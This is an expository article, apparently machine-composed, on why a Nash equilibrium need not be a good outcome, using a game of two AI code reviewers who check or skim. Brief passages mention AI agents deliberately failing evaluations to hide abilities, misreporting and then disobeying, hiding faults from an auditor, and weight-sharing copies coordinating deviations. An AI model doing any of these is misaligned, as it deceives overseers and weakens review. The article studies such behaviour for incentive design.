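# Why a Nash equilibrium can be a bad outcome: existence and desirability in mechanism design for AI

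## Games, mechanisms and equilibria

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Its best-known concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per participant, such that nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash introduced it in 1950 for games with any number of players. In mechanism design, a field of economics that Leonid Hurwicz opened in 1960, a designer starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will bring it about.

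Researchers now apply both fields to AI by treating models as players, and rewards, reviews and permissions as the rules of a game. They often try to prove that the behaviour they want is a Nash equilibrium. Such a proof is useful but limited, because an equilibrium can leave every participant worse off than some other outcome would, and the same rules can have both a good equilibrium and a bad one.

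### The parts of a game

*Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines a game by its players, a finite set of "pure" strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of action, and a payoff is a number that expresses how much a player wants an outcome. Players may also randomize by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their pure strategies. Its payoff is the average payoff the player can expect.

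A combination with one strategy for each player is a profile. Write s for a profile, sᵢ for player i's part in it, s₋ᵢ for what everyone else does, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. A best response is a strategy that earns player i the most against a given s₋ᵢ. The profile s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ,

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

So in equilibrium, each player plays a best response to the others' strategies. Because the inequality is weak (≥), a player may be indifferent between the equilibrium strategy and another one. The condition also considers only one player's change at a time. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) assumed that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others, so strategies can be in equilibrium even if two players could gain by changing theirs together.

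A dominant strategy is a best response to everything the other players might do, so a player who has one need not predict their choices. An example in Nash's paper shows that all players can follow dominant strategies and still reach a bad outcome. Two players each choose between a soft and a hard strategy (the names are added here; Nash used letters). Each gets 1 if both play soft and −1 if both play hard. If they differ, the hard player gets 10 and the soft player gets −10. Hard is the better response both to soft (10 rather than 1) and to hard (−1 rather than −10), so both players choose it. The only equilibrium therefore gives each player −1, although each would get 1 if both played soft. Games with this structure are now called Prisoner's Dilemmas.

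Economists call the move from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one player gains and nobody loses. A stronger way to compare outcomes is by welfare, a score that combines the payoffs of a stated group, usually by adding them. Here the players' welfare is −2 in equilibrium and 2 when both play soft. Adding payoffs assumes that they share a common unit. Nash, writing about cooperative games, thought it unnecessarily restrictive to assume that different players' payoffs are even comparable. A Pareto comparison does not need that assumption, but it cannot rank two outcomes when one player prefers the first and another prefers the second.

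### The checking game

Suppose two AI reviewers examine the same change to a program. Each chooses whether to check it properly or skim it, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives reviewer A's payoff first and reviewer B's second.

| | B checks | B skims |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A skims** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

These numbers could come from a rule under which a fault counts only when both reviewers report it. Two careful reviewers earn the full reward, but a careful reviewer whose partner skims gets no reward for the work. Skimming takes little effort and earns an intermediate payoff of 3 whatever the partner does.

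Two of the four cells are equilibria. If both reviewers check, a reviewer who switches to skimming drops from 4 to 3, so neither has a reason to switch. If both skim, a reviewer who switches to checking drops from 3 to 0, so this is an equilibrium too. In the other two cells, one reviewer checks alone and gets 0 but could get 3 by skimming, so neither cell is an equilibrium.

The mixed equilibrium takes a line of algebra. Let p be the probability that B checks. If A checks, A expects

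4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p,

and if A skims, A gets 3 for certain. Checking is the better choice when 4p > 3, that is, when p is above 3/4, and skimming is better when p is below 3/4. At exactly 3/4 the two choices pay the same, so A has no reason to avoid either of them and is content to randomize. For B to be content to randomize as well, A must check with probability 3/4 by the same argument. When both do so, neither can gain by changing, and each expects 3.

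No other equilibrium exists. If one reviewer always checks or always skims, the other's only best response is to do the same. That leaves profiles in which both randomize, and a reviewer randomizes only if the other checks with probability exactly 3/4.

In the mixed equilibrium, both reviewers check in 9 cases out of 16, yet each earns on average no more than if both always skimmed, because in 6 cases out of 16 one of them checks alone and gets nothing. If welfare is the sum of the two reviewers' payoffs, it is 8 when both check, 6 when both skim, and 6 on average in the mixed equilibrium.

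Philosophers and economists know this game as the stag hunt. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, took the story from Rousseau and used the same payoffs: 4 each for hunters who bring down a deer together, 3 for a hunter who settles for a hare, and 0 for one who waits for the deer alone. He contrasted it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who cooperates gets less than it would by defecting, whatever the other player does. In the stag hunt neither strategy is dominant, and the sensible choice depends on what a player believes about the other. A reviewer in the checking game may likewise skim simply because it expects its partner to skim, without being lazy or hostile to its task.

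### Choosing the rules

The numbers in the table depend on somebody's decisions about what the reviewers may report, when a fault counts and what each reviewer earns, and different decisions would have produced a different game. The Mathematical Association of America (2007) described mechanism design as the art of formulating a game's rules to achieve a specific outcome. In Hurwicz's more exact definition, as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) reports it, the participants in a mechanism send messages to each other or to a centre, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. Given what the participants want and believe, the rule has one or more equilibria, which are the designer's predictions.

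The oldest example of mechanism design is probably the division of a cake, which *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses to explain the idea to AI researchers. Two agents each want as much cake as possible, and a human wants an equal split. If the cutter may also choose first, it takes everything. If the cutter must choose second, it is just as greedy but cuts the cake in half, because it expects the other agent to take the larger piece.

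Mechanisms are harder to design when participants know things that the designer does not, such as what an object is worth to them. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting of this private information is an equilibrium or, in a stronger sense, if honesty is each participant's best choice whatever the others do. The second-price auction, which Zhang and colleagues also describe, meets the stronger standard. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at 10 can never do better than by bidding 10. If the highest rival bid is 7, an honest bid wins and gains 3, a higher bid gains the same 3, and a bid under 7 loses the item. If the highest rival bid is 12, an honest bid gains nothing, but winning would mean paying 12 for something worth 10.

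Small changes to the rules can destroy this property. The Nobel Prize summary gives the example of Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who might buy it. Each names a price, and if his is higher than hers, they trade halfway between the two. Because each bid affects the trading price, Erika asks for more than the piano is worth to her and Peter offers less than it is worth to him. When both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, in the best equilibrium with bids that are linear functions of valuations, they trade only if Peter's valuation exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4, so they miss some trades that would have benefited both.

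Much of the literature concentrates on incentive-compatible mechanisms because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, a designer can get the same outcome from a mechanism that asks participants for their private information and in which honest answers are an equilibrium. This greatly narrows the search for good rules. But the new mechanism may have other equilibria too, which is why Eric Maskin's later theory of full implementation requires every equilibrium to be acceptable.

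### Who plays when the subject is AI

It is less obvious who the players are with AI systems than in an auction, where each bidder is a player, and researchers have given several answers.

In much work on training, the players are the models' policies, the rules that map an input to a distribution over outputs. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. In the most common setup, two policies answer the same prompts, and each is scored by how often people would prefer its answer. If the objective has no other terms, an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival policy. Other setups pit an attacker that writes harmful prompts against a defender that must withstand them, or a generator of answers against an evaluator.

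Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, treat AI agents as players whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know. The designer asks for a report, for instance through an evaluation before release, and sets rewards or permissions based on it. An agent can hide abilities by failing tests on purpose, but it cannot fake abilities it lacks. Because these agents act as well as report, incentive compatibility has to cover both honesty and obedience. Deterring lying and disobedience separately is not enough, because an agent might gain by misreporting and then disobeying the instruction it receives.

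People and firms can also be the players, with the AI system as part of the rules. Braverman (2021), in *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money*, points out that an algorithm becomes a mechanism once its inputs come from people with a stake in its output, and gives search engine optimization as one example. The same can happen with human feedback, and Cai and colleagues describe studies in which groups misreport their preferences to pull the trained model their way. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists the token auction among its topics under mechanisms and AI. In that auction, language models represent the participants, so the game involves both a player and the principal it acts for.

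Bergemann and colleagues offer two readings of what a language model's payoffs could be. On the literal reading, a model's preferences are its rewards, though they concede that training combines rewards in ways that leave the resulting preferences opaque. On the other, "preference" is shorthand for coherent behaviour: if a model's choices are consistent enough, an analyst can represent them as if the model were maximizing something. The second reading is safer and is enough for equilibrium analysis, but if a model's choices shift with the wording of a prompt, the analyst has no fixed payoffs to put in the table.

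The outcome can depend on who counts as a player. If two firms each deploy a reviewer and each reviewer follows its own score, the checking game applies as written. If one developer trains both reviewers to maximize the sum of their scores, there is in effect a single player, who would pick the cell worth 8. Two copies of one model fall between these cases. A change to their shared weights alters both reviewers at once, so Nash's assumption that each acts independently looks doubtful. The table also leaves out the user who relies on the review. Bergemann and colleagues give the human a payoff separate from the agents', and any claim about welfare has to state whether the sum includes that payoff.

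### Four questions about any mechanism

Whether a game has an equilibrium, whether it has only one, whether the equilibrium is good and whether the players will reach it are separate questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. Engineers face nearly the same questions. *Methodologies for Analyzing Equilibria in Wireless Games* (2009) covers existence, uniqueness, the selection of one equilibrium among several, and ways to change the game when the selected one is inefficient.

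Existence is usually the easiest question to settle, since Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize. That equilibrium need not be unique. The soft-and-hard game has only one, but the checking game has three. Auctions of the kind Erika and Peter used tend to have many, and according to the Nobel Prize summary, very little trade takes place in some of these equilibria.

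Even a unique equilibrium can be bad, as the soft-and-hard game shows. Calling an equilibrium good requires a standard outside the definition of equilibrium, such as the players' welfare, the user's welfare or the honesty of the reports, and these standards can conflict. When the standard is welfare, the price of anarchy measures how far the worst equilibrium falls short of the best achievable outcome. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of language models on 1,535 formal games, scores equilibrium play and welfare-maximizing play separately. Without any intervention, six models averaged 0.44 on equilibrium play and 0.62 on welfare-maximizing play.

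Whether players reach a Nash equilibrium depends on how they learn and what they expect, neither of which is part of the definition. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that no adjustment process that meets a minimal set of requirements leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. This is a practical concern for AI training, so Cai and colleagues treat the convergence of a training method as a separate result from the existence of the equilibrium it is meant to reach. Even in the checking game, where the good equilibrium is easy to see, a reviewer who thinks its partner is equally likely to check or skim will skim, because it expects 3 from skimming and 2 from checking.

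## What the existence theorem proves and what it leaves out

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium point, though the equilibrium may require mixed strategies. A game is finite if it has finitely many players and each player has finitely many pure strategies. The theorem has no other conditions, so the players' interests may coincide or conflict, and the payoffs can be any numbers.

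The theorem would be false without mixed strategies. Suppose an agent hides a fault in one of two files and an auditor has time to open only one. The auditor gets 1 for finding the fault and −1 for missing it, and the agent gets the reverse. Whichever files they choose, one of them would do better by switching, so no pure equilibrium exists. But if each picks a file by tossing a fair coin, neither can do better by changing strategy.

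### How the proof works

Nash proved the theorem in about a page in his 1950 note. He credited David Gale with suggesting the use of Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem, which shortened the proof. A fixed point is a point that a mapping sends to itself. Kakutani had reformulated a lemma from John von Neumann's 1937 model of economic growth, and Debreu (1975) credits Nash with first applying the result to a problem of social equilibrium.

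The proof begins with the set of all mixed-strategy profiles. In the checking game, a profile is a pair (p, q), the probabilities that reviewers A and B check, so the set is a square with sides of length 1. In any finite game this set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. It is also compact, which here means that it is bounded and includes its edges.

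The next step is to match each profile with all the profiles made up of best responses to it. Reviewers in the checking game switch from skimming to checking at 3/4, so the profile (0.5, 0.9) is matched with (1, 0), while (3/4, 3/4), where both are indifferent, is matched with every profile in the square. Because one profile can be matched with many, mathematicians call this a correspondence rather than a function.

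The best-response correspondence has the properties that Kakutani's theorem requires:

- Every profile has at least one best response, because each player has finitely many pure strategies and one of them must pay the most.
- The set of best responses is convex. If two strategies are both best responses, they pay the same, and since the payoff of a mixture is an average, any mixture of them pays the same too.
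- The graph is closed. If a series of profiles approaches a limit, and best responses to them approach a limit as well, then the second limit is a best response to the first. Otherwise some other strategy would pay strictly more at the limit, and because payoffs change continuously, it would already have paid more just before.

Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, states Kakutani's result: a correspondence with these properties, from a compact convex set in Euclidean space to itself, has a fixed point. Here a fixed point is a profile that belongs to its own set of best responses, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. The checking game's three equilibria are (0, 0), (3/4, 3/4) and (1, 1).

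In 1951 Nash gave another proof, which he considered a big improvement. It needs only Brouwer's older theorem, which concerns ordinary continuous functions. The proof uses a function that adjusts each player's mixture of strategies. A pure strategy's gain is how much more the player would get from it than from the present mixture, or zero if the player would get less. The function adds each gain to that strategy's probability, then divides by 1 plus the sum of the player's gains so that the probabilities still add up to 1. For example, if both reviewers check half the time, each expects 2.5 and could get 3 by skimming. The gain from skimming is 0.5, so the probability of checking falls from 1/2 to (1/2)/1.5 = 1/3.

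Brouwer's theorem implies that this rule leaves at least one profile unchanged, and any such profile must be an equilibrium. Each player's mixture includes some strategy that pays no more than the mixture's average, so that strategy's gain is zero. The rule would shrink its probability if the divisor were greater than 1. Since the profile is unchanged, the divisor must be 1, which happens only when every gain is zero, so no player can improve by switching strategies.

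### Why no welfare conclusion follows

In the step just worked out, each reviewer shifts towards the choice that pays better, and both end up with less. At 1/2 each expects 2.5, and at 1/3 each expects about 2.44. Nothing in either proof rules this out, because the only comparisons in them have the form

uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

which is the difference between what one player gets from two of its own strategies while everyone else stays put. Nash never adds one player's payoff to another's, and never compares two outcomes that differ in what several players do.

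If player i receives an extra payoff that depends only on the other players' choices, that payoff appears in both terms of the formula and cancels. Every best response stays the same, and therefore so does every equilibrium, but welfare can change by any amount.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from Nash's paper, a player gets exactly 9 more from playing hard than from playing soft, whatever the other player does. The rest of the player's payoff depends on the other's choice, and is 1 if the other plays soft and −10 if the other plays hard. If that −10 were 1 instead, hard play would no longer hurt anyone.

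| | Nash's game | Hard play made harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both soft | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| One soft, one hard | −10, 10 | 1, 10 |
| Both hard | −1, −1 | 10, 10 |

The two games have the same best responses and the same single equilibrium, in which both players play hard. If welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs, this equilibrium is the worst outcome in the middle column and the best in the right-hand column. An argument that uses only best responses applies equally to both games, so it cannot show that an equilibrium is good.

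The theorem does not depend on players wanting the highest payoff. *A generalization of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* replaces maximization with a wider class of goals, and one of its examples uses an average instead of a maximum. The proof follows the same steps, with convex best responses, a closed graph and a fixed point. It shows that the players' choices can be mutually consistent, given each player's goal.

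Two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, are a partial exception. Nash noted that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of such a game, which need not be true in other games. But the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so no outcome is better or worse for the two combined. A third party, such as the user of a system trained by having an attacker play against a defender, may still care a great deal which equilibrium the two reach.

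### Games with infinitely many strategies

Nash's theorem does not cover games in which players choose from infinitely many values, such as bids, prices or levels of effort. Gérard Debreu extended it to such games in 1952, proving that they can have a pure equilibrium even if each player's choice restricts what the others may do. Without those restrictions, a pure equilibrium exists if each player chooses from a compact convex set, payoffs are continuous, and each player's payoff is quasi-concave in its own strategy, meaning that it has no separate peaks as that strategy varies. Ky Fan later restated Nash's theorem in similarly general terms, and *The Nash Equilibrium Theorem in the Fixed Point Theory* sets out his version.

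Glicksberg dropped the condition on peaks by letting players randomize. If the sets of pure strategies are compact and the payoffs continuous, a mixed equilibrium exists. He added that this remains true when players are restricted to closed, convex sets of mixed strategies. The convexity requirement matters for AI because a neural network of fixed size often cannot represent every mixture of two policies that it can represent individually, so a game between networks may fall outside the theorem.

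An equilibrium may also fail to exist when the strategy sets are not compact. In one such game, two players each name a whole number, with no upper limit. The higher number wins 1, the lower gets nothing, and a tie gives each player 1/2. Against any strategy, mixed or pure, a player can bring its expected payoff as close to 1 as it likes by naming a large enough number. In an equilibrium, each player's expected payoff would therefore have to be 1, but the two payoffs always add up to 1, so no equilibrium exists.

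A game can also lack a pure equilibrium when payoffs jump, as they often do in contests. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies creators who compete for attention on a platform while AI tools reuse the creators' work. In one example, two creators each choose an effort between 0 and 1, and a quarter of that effort is subtracted from their payoff. The first creator's quality is half its effort, and the second's equals its effort. The creator with the higher quality gets all the attention, worth 1, and they share it if they tie. At a tie, the second creator can gain by adding a little effort and taking all the attention. If one creator is ahead, the other does better by dropping to zero effort, unless it is already there. The leader can then halve its effort and still win, so no pair of efforts is a pure equilibrium.

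This argument does not rule out a mixed equilibrium. Carmona and Podczeck describe research, beginning with Dasgupta and Maskin in 1986, that has proved equilibria exist in many games with discontinuous payoffs. But those results require conditions of their own, and a designer who writes a winner-takes-all rule cannot rely on Nash's theorem alone to show that an equilibrium exists.

### Pure equilibria and odd numbers

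Designers often want a pure equilibrium, since few would be happy to deploy a reviewer that checks only three times in four. Every finite potential game has a pure equilibrium. In a potential game, a single function Φ of the whole strategy profile changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. Because the game is finite, Φ has a highest value, and at a profile where Φ reaches it, no player can gain by changing alone. Players who improve their payoffs one at a time must also eventually stop, because each change raises Φ.

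The checking game and the Prisoner's Dilemma are both potential games, but Φ does not measure the common good in either of them.

| Profile | Φ | Sum of the players' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking game: both check | 1 | 8 |
| Checking game: one checks, one skims | 0 | 3 |
| Checking game: both skim | 3 | 6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both soft | 0 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: one soft, one hard | 9 | 0 |
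| Prisoner's Dilemma: both hard | 18 | −2 |

In the checking game, Φ is highest when both reviewers skim. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each time a player switches to hard play, Φ rises by 9 and the players' welfare falls by 2.

Pure equilibria also exist when the players' efforts reinforce each other. Ohayon and colleagues propose replacing the contest with a rule that gives each creator a fixed share multiplied by its own quality. They assume that one creator's effort never reduces what another gains from working harder. Then a pure equilibrium always exists, and one of the equilibria has the highest total quality and is at least as good for every creator as any other. This result guarantees much more than Nash's theorem does, but it only compares the equilibria with each other. Choosing the shares that maximize total quality at this equilibrium is NP-hard, and so is getting reasonably close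 in the general case.

Without such structure, designers can face both problems. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Compromise in Opinion Formation* analyses games in which people voice a compromise between their own beliefs and the opinions of k neighbours. For every k, some of these games have no pure equilibrium. In others, even the best pure equilibrium is inefficient, by a factor that can grow in proportion to k.

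Nearly all finite games have an odd number of equilibria, counting mixed ones. John Harsanyi published a new proof of this in 1973, and a simple picture shows why it holds. The graph of a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself starts on or above the diagonal line where output equals input, and ends on or below it. If the graph never touches the diagonal without crossing it, it crosses downwards exactly once more than upwards, so the number of crossings is odd. A similar count works in higher dimensions. In the checking game, the two pure equilibria count as downward crossings and the mixed one as an upward crossing.

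Exceptions to the odd-number result require some payoffs to be exactly equal. One of Nash's examples gives two players a payoff of 1 each if both choose their first strategy and 0 otherwise. It has two equilibria, because when both choose their second strategy, neither gains by switching alone. If each player's payoff from that outcome were 0.01 instead of 0, there would be a third, mixed equilibrium. If it were −0.01, only the good equilibrium would remain. The odd-number result is stronger than existence, since an odd number is never zero, but it also doesn't show whether any equilibrium is good.

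### A unique equilibrium can be the worst outcome

A game's only equilibrium can still be a bad outcome, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. If the players choose "hard" with probabilities p and q, their expected payoffs add up to 2 − 2p − 2q. The equilibrium, p = q = 1, has the lowest total of any strategy profile, pure or mixed.

Nash's labels for his example games concern how well an analyst can predict play. He called a game "solvable" if players could take their strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium together. The Prisoner's Dilemma is solvable and even has what he called a "strong solution", so its play is very predictable. Another of his games pays both players 1 if their choices match and −10 if they do not. He called it "unsolvable", although two of its three equilibria give both players the best payoff in the game.

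Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, a paper on agents that learn to share rewards, constructed an even starker case, which they named the Nash Paradox. Two players each choose a number x between 0 and 1 and try to make their own loss small:

f₁ = x₁² + 1/(x₂² + κ)

f₂ = x₂² + 1/(x₁² + κ)

Here κ is a constant between 0 and 1. It must be above 0 to keep the loss at x = 0 finite. We can think of x as effort that raises the loss of the player who makes it and lowers only the other player's. Player 1 can't change the second term of f₁, so its best choice is x₁ = 0 whatever player 2 does, and the same goes for player 2. The only equilibrium is therefore (0, 0), where each player loses 1/κ.

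The total loss is the sum of the two players' losses, and each player's effort x contributes x² + 1/(x² + κ) to it. This contribution is smallest when x² = 1 − κ, where it equals 2 − κ. It is largest at either x = 0, where it equals 1/κ, or x = 1, where it equals 1 + 1/(1 + κ). The value at x = 0 is larger when κ² + κ < 1, which holds for κ below about 0.618. For these values of κ, the only equilibrium, in which both players choose x = 0, gives the greatest total loss possible in the game.

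| κ | Loss each in equilibrium (x = 0) | Lowest equal loss | Loss each at x = 1 | Equilibrium loss ÷ lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.91 | 5.26 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.56 | 1.04 |

The last column is the price of anarchy. Gemp and colleagues give it as 1/κ, but the ratio of the losses they report, 1/κ to 2 − κ, is 1/(κ(2 − κ)). Both expressions grow without limit as κ approaches 0.

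Better learning does not help. Under gradient descent, each player repeatedly adjusts x to lower its own loss, which here always means moving towards 0. If κ is 0.1 and both start at the best point, their losses climb from 1.9 to 10, even though each adjustment would have helped the player who made it if the other had not moved. Some learning methods account for how a player's update will affect the other player's next one. According to Gemp and colleagues, these methods also end up at (0, 0), because neither player's effort changes how much the other gains from effort. They attribute the problem to the game rather than the learning, and propose changing the game by mixing part of each player's loss into the other's. If both minimized the average of the two losses, each would choose the x that is best for the pair.

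### What kind of stability an equilibrium has

An equilibrium is stable, but only against one player departing alone. That stability is still useful to a designer, because any outcome that is not an equilibrium gives some player a reason to depart alone, so something outside the game has to hold it in place.

Players at a Nash equilibrium can sometimes gain by changing together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches to soft alone loses 9, but if both players switch, each gains 2. Game theorists call an equilibrium strong if no group of players can change together in a way that benefits all its members. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, so no theorem can guarantee one in every finite game. AI agents that exchange messages may be able to coordinate a joint change, with good or bad results. Copies of a model that share weights may also change together without planning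 to.

The condition also doesn't imply that players will return to an equilibrium after a small disturbance. In the mixed equilibrium of the checking game, both reviewers check with probability 0.75. If they check with probability 0.7 instead, the adjustment rule Nash used in his second existence proof moves them to about 0.61, and repeating it moves them further from the equilibrium. Nash described the worse equilibrium in his 1-or-0 example as "an example of instability".

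Ohayon and colleagues use "stable" in another sense, calling a mechanism stable if every game it produces has at least one pure equilibrium. This definition only requires equilibria to exist, so it would still hold for a mechanism whose sole equilibrium was as bad as the one in the Nash Paradox.

Even a pure equilibrium in which every player would strictly lose by deviating alone can be fragile, especially in a large group. In a ten-reviewer version of the checking game, checking pays 4 if all the others check and 0 if any of them skims, while skimming still pays 3. Everyone checking is an equilibrium for any number of reviewers, but it is harder to sustain in a larger group if each reviewer occasionally skims by accident, independently of the rest. With two reviewers, checking is better as long as the other skims less than 25% of the time. With ten, checking is better only if the probability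 that all nine others check is above 75%, so an error rate of 4% each is enough to make skimming pay more.

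## Several equilibria and which one is played

Each reviewer's doubt about the others makes checking hard to sustain in the ten-reviewer game, and it matters even with two reviewers. Both pure equilibria of the checking game are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone is strictly worse off. Refinements of Nash equilibrium are extra conditions intended to exclude implausible equilibria, but van Damme and Carlsson point out in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993) that strict equilibria satisfy all the established ones. To predict whether the reviewers will check or skim, we therefore need a separate theory of equilibrium selection.

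Which equilibrium is played usually affects welfare. Nehzati proved in *No Welfare Ties Between Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria* (2026) that when payoffs are smooth and strategy sets are open (they exclude their own edges), different pure equilibria typically have different total payoffs. The proof compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. If each of n players chooses d numbers, a pair of profiles contains 2 × n × d unknowns. Requiring both profiles to be equilibria gives the same number of equations, and requiring equal welfare adds one more. With more equations than unknowns, ties occur only by coincidence, and almost any small change in the payoffs removes them. The theorem does not cover finite games or mixed strategies. In the checking game, for example, the mixed equilibrium has the same total payoff as skimming.

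### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared equilibria in two ways in their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. By the first, one equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets a higher payoff in it. Checking payoff-dominates skimming because each reviewer gets 4 instead of 3.

Risk dominance compares equilibria by how much each player would lose by being the only one to deviate. In a two-player game with two strict equilibria, we multiply the two players' losses for each equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant.

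Both check: (4 − 3) × (4 − 3) = 1

Both skim: (3 − 0) × (3 − 0) = 9

So skimming is risk dominant. The comparison doesn't require the players' payoffs to share a unit, because multiplying reviewer A's payoffs by ten would multiply both products by ten and leave their order unchanged.

The products account for uncertainty about what the partner will do. Skimming gives a payoff of 3 whatever the partner does, while checking is better only if the partner checks with probability above 3/4.

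Harsanyi and Selten then asked what the reviewers should believe about each other if they know only that the solution will be one of the two pure equilibria. In their procedure, an outside observer treats a reviewer's confidence that its partner will check as equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Skimming is the better choice for three-quarters of those numbers, so the observer predicts that each reviewer will skim with probability 3/4. The reviewers adopt this prediction as their starting belief, so each doubts its partner more once it considers that the partner has doubts too. Checking is now worth only 4 × 1/4 = 1, while skimming is still worth 3, so both skim.

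If the payoff from skimming were less than 2, the same procedure would favour checking, although both equilibria would still exist. A designer can therefore change which equilibrium is risk dominant without removing either.

Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the tension with a bet. A person who accepts it wins $10,000 if a second person, whom they cannot contact, accepts a similar bet, and loses $90,000 if the second person declines. Both do best if both accept, but someone who cares only about the average amount won or lost should accept only if they are at least 90% sure that the other will. Van Damme and Carlsson thought that many people would hesitate even if the two could talk first.

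When the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, though they acknowledged that the justification for this was questionable. Their 1988 theory therefore selects checking, even though skimming is risk dominant. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, dropped this priority. He measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, and from this estimated how likely each equilibrium is to emerge. In the checking game, this newer theory favours skimming.

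### Focal points

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate on an option because it stands out to all of them. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate, a majority chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Grand Central's advantage is that people expect others to think of it, since the payoffs don't favour it over another station.

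In the checking game, the best equilibrium for both players is an obvious candidate for a focal point. Van Damme and Carlsson reconstruct the argument for it from Schelling's principle of tacit bargaining. On this argument, the players know they would agree to check if they could communicate, so they can reach the same conclusion without communicating. Van Damme and Carlsson do not find this wholly convincing, because it comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group. A reviewer who decides alone still needs a reason to be more than 75% confident that its partner will check.

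A focal point also depends on features that the payoff table omits, such as the names of the actions or what happened last time. If the reviewers' instructions described a quick skim as standard practice, skimming could become focal with no change in the payoffs. Focal points are therefore useful to a designer, who can often choose the wording, but the payoffs alone are not enough to predict firmly which equilibrium will be played.

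Experiments with people support neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance as a general rule. Van Damme and Carlsson cite two studies from 1990 in which subjects frequently failed to coordinate on the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, one equilibrium of a two-player game was both payoff dominant and risk dominant, yet only half of the subjects chose the corresponding strategy.

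### Global games

Most equilibrium analysis assumes that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that every player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. A global game drops this assumption. Its payoffs come from a random draw, and each player observes them with some error. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that in games with two players and two strategies, even a vanishingly small error forces players to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium.

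A proof in their stag hunt paper is easy to apply to the checking game. Let x be the payoff from skimming, which was 3 in the original table. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 5, and each reviewer sees a slightly inaccurate estimate of it. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution.

1. A reviewer whose estimate is above 4 skims, because checking never pays more than 4.
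2. Now take a reviewer whose estimate is exactly 4. Its partner's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the partner skims at least half the time. Checking is worth at most 4 × 1/2 = 2, so this reviewer skims too.
3. A reviewer with a slightly lower estimate can now reason the same way. The boundary keeps moving down as long as it is above 2, since a reviewer on the boundary never expects more than 2 from checking.
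4. At the other end, a reviewer whose estimate is below 0 checks. The mirror image of the argument moves that boundary up to 2.

Each reviewer therefore skims if its estimate is above 2 and checks if it is below 2. When x is 3 and the errors are small, both skim.

This holds however small the errors are. Both reviewers can be certain that x lies between 2.9 and 3.1 without this being common knowledge. Each has to consider what its partner thinks it thinks, and a long enough chain of such beliefs reaches games in which skimming has a payoff above 4. The argument starts from those games, so it would fail if everyone could rule them out at the outset.

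*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) identified the general logic. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's strategy is a best response whenever that player assigns probability at least p to the others playing their parts. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on global games give the same definition and describe the risk-dominant choice as roughly the best response to a uniform belief about the other player. Checking is 3/4-dominant and skimming is 1/4-dominant. The paper also defines the belief potential of an information system, which roughly measures how readily a belief about a few situations spreads to all the others through players' beliefs about each other. If an equilibrium's p is below the belief potential, players must choose that equilibrium, including in games with many actions.

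According to *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, later work extended the approach to many players and actions when the players' choices reinforce each other, and experiments strongly support it. But the prediction depends on how the players' uncertainty arises. In the proof above, both reviewers estimate the same x, so their estimates are correlated. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each come across a hare independently, and the prediction changes. In the checking game, suppose each reviewer has an independent chance ε of being so overloaded that it always skims. If its partner checks whenever it can, a reviewer who is not overloaded can expect 4(1 − ε) from checking. That is at least 3 when ε is 1/4 or less, so the good equilibrium survives.

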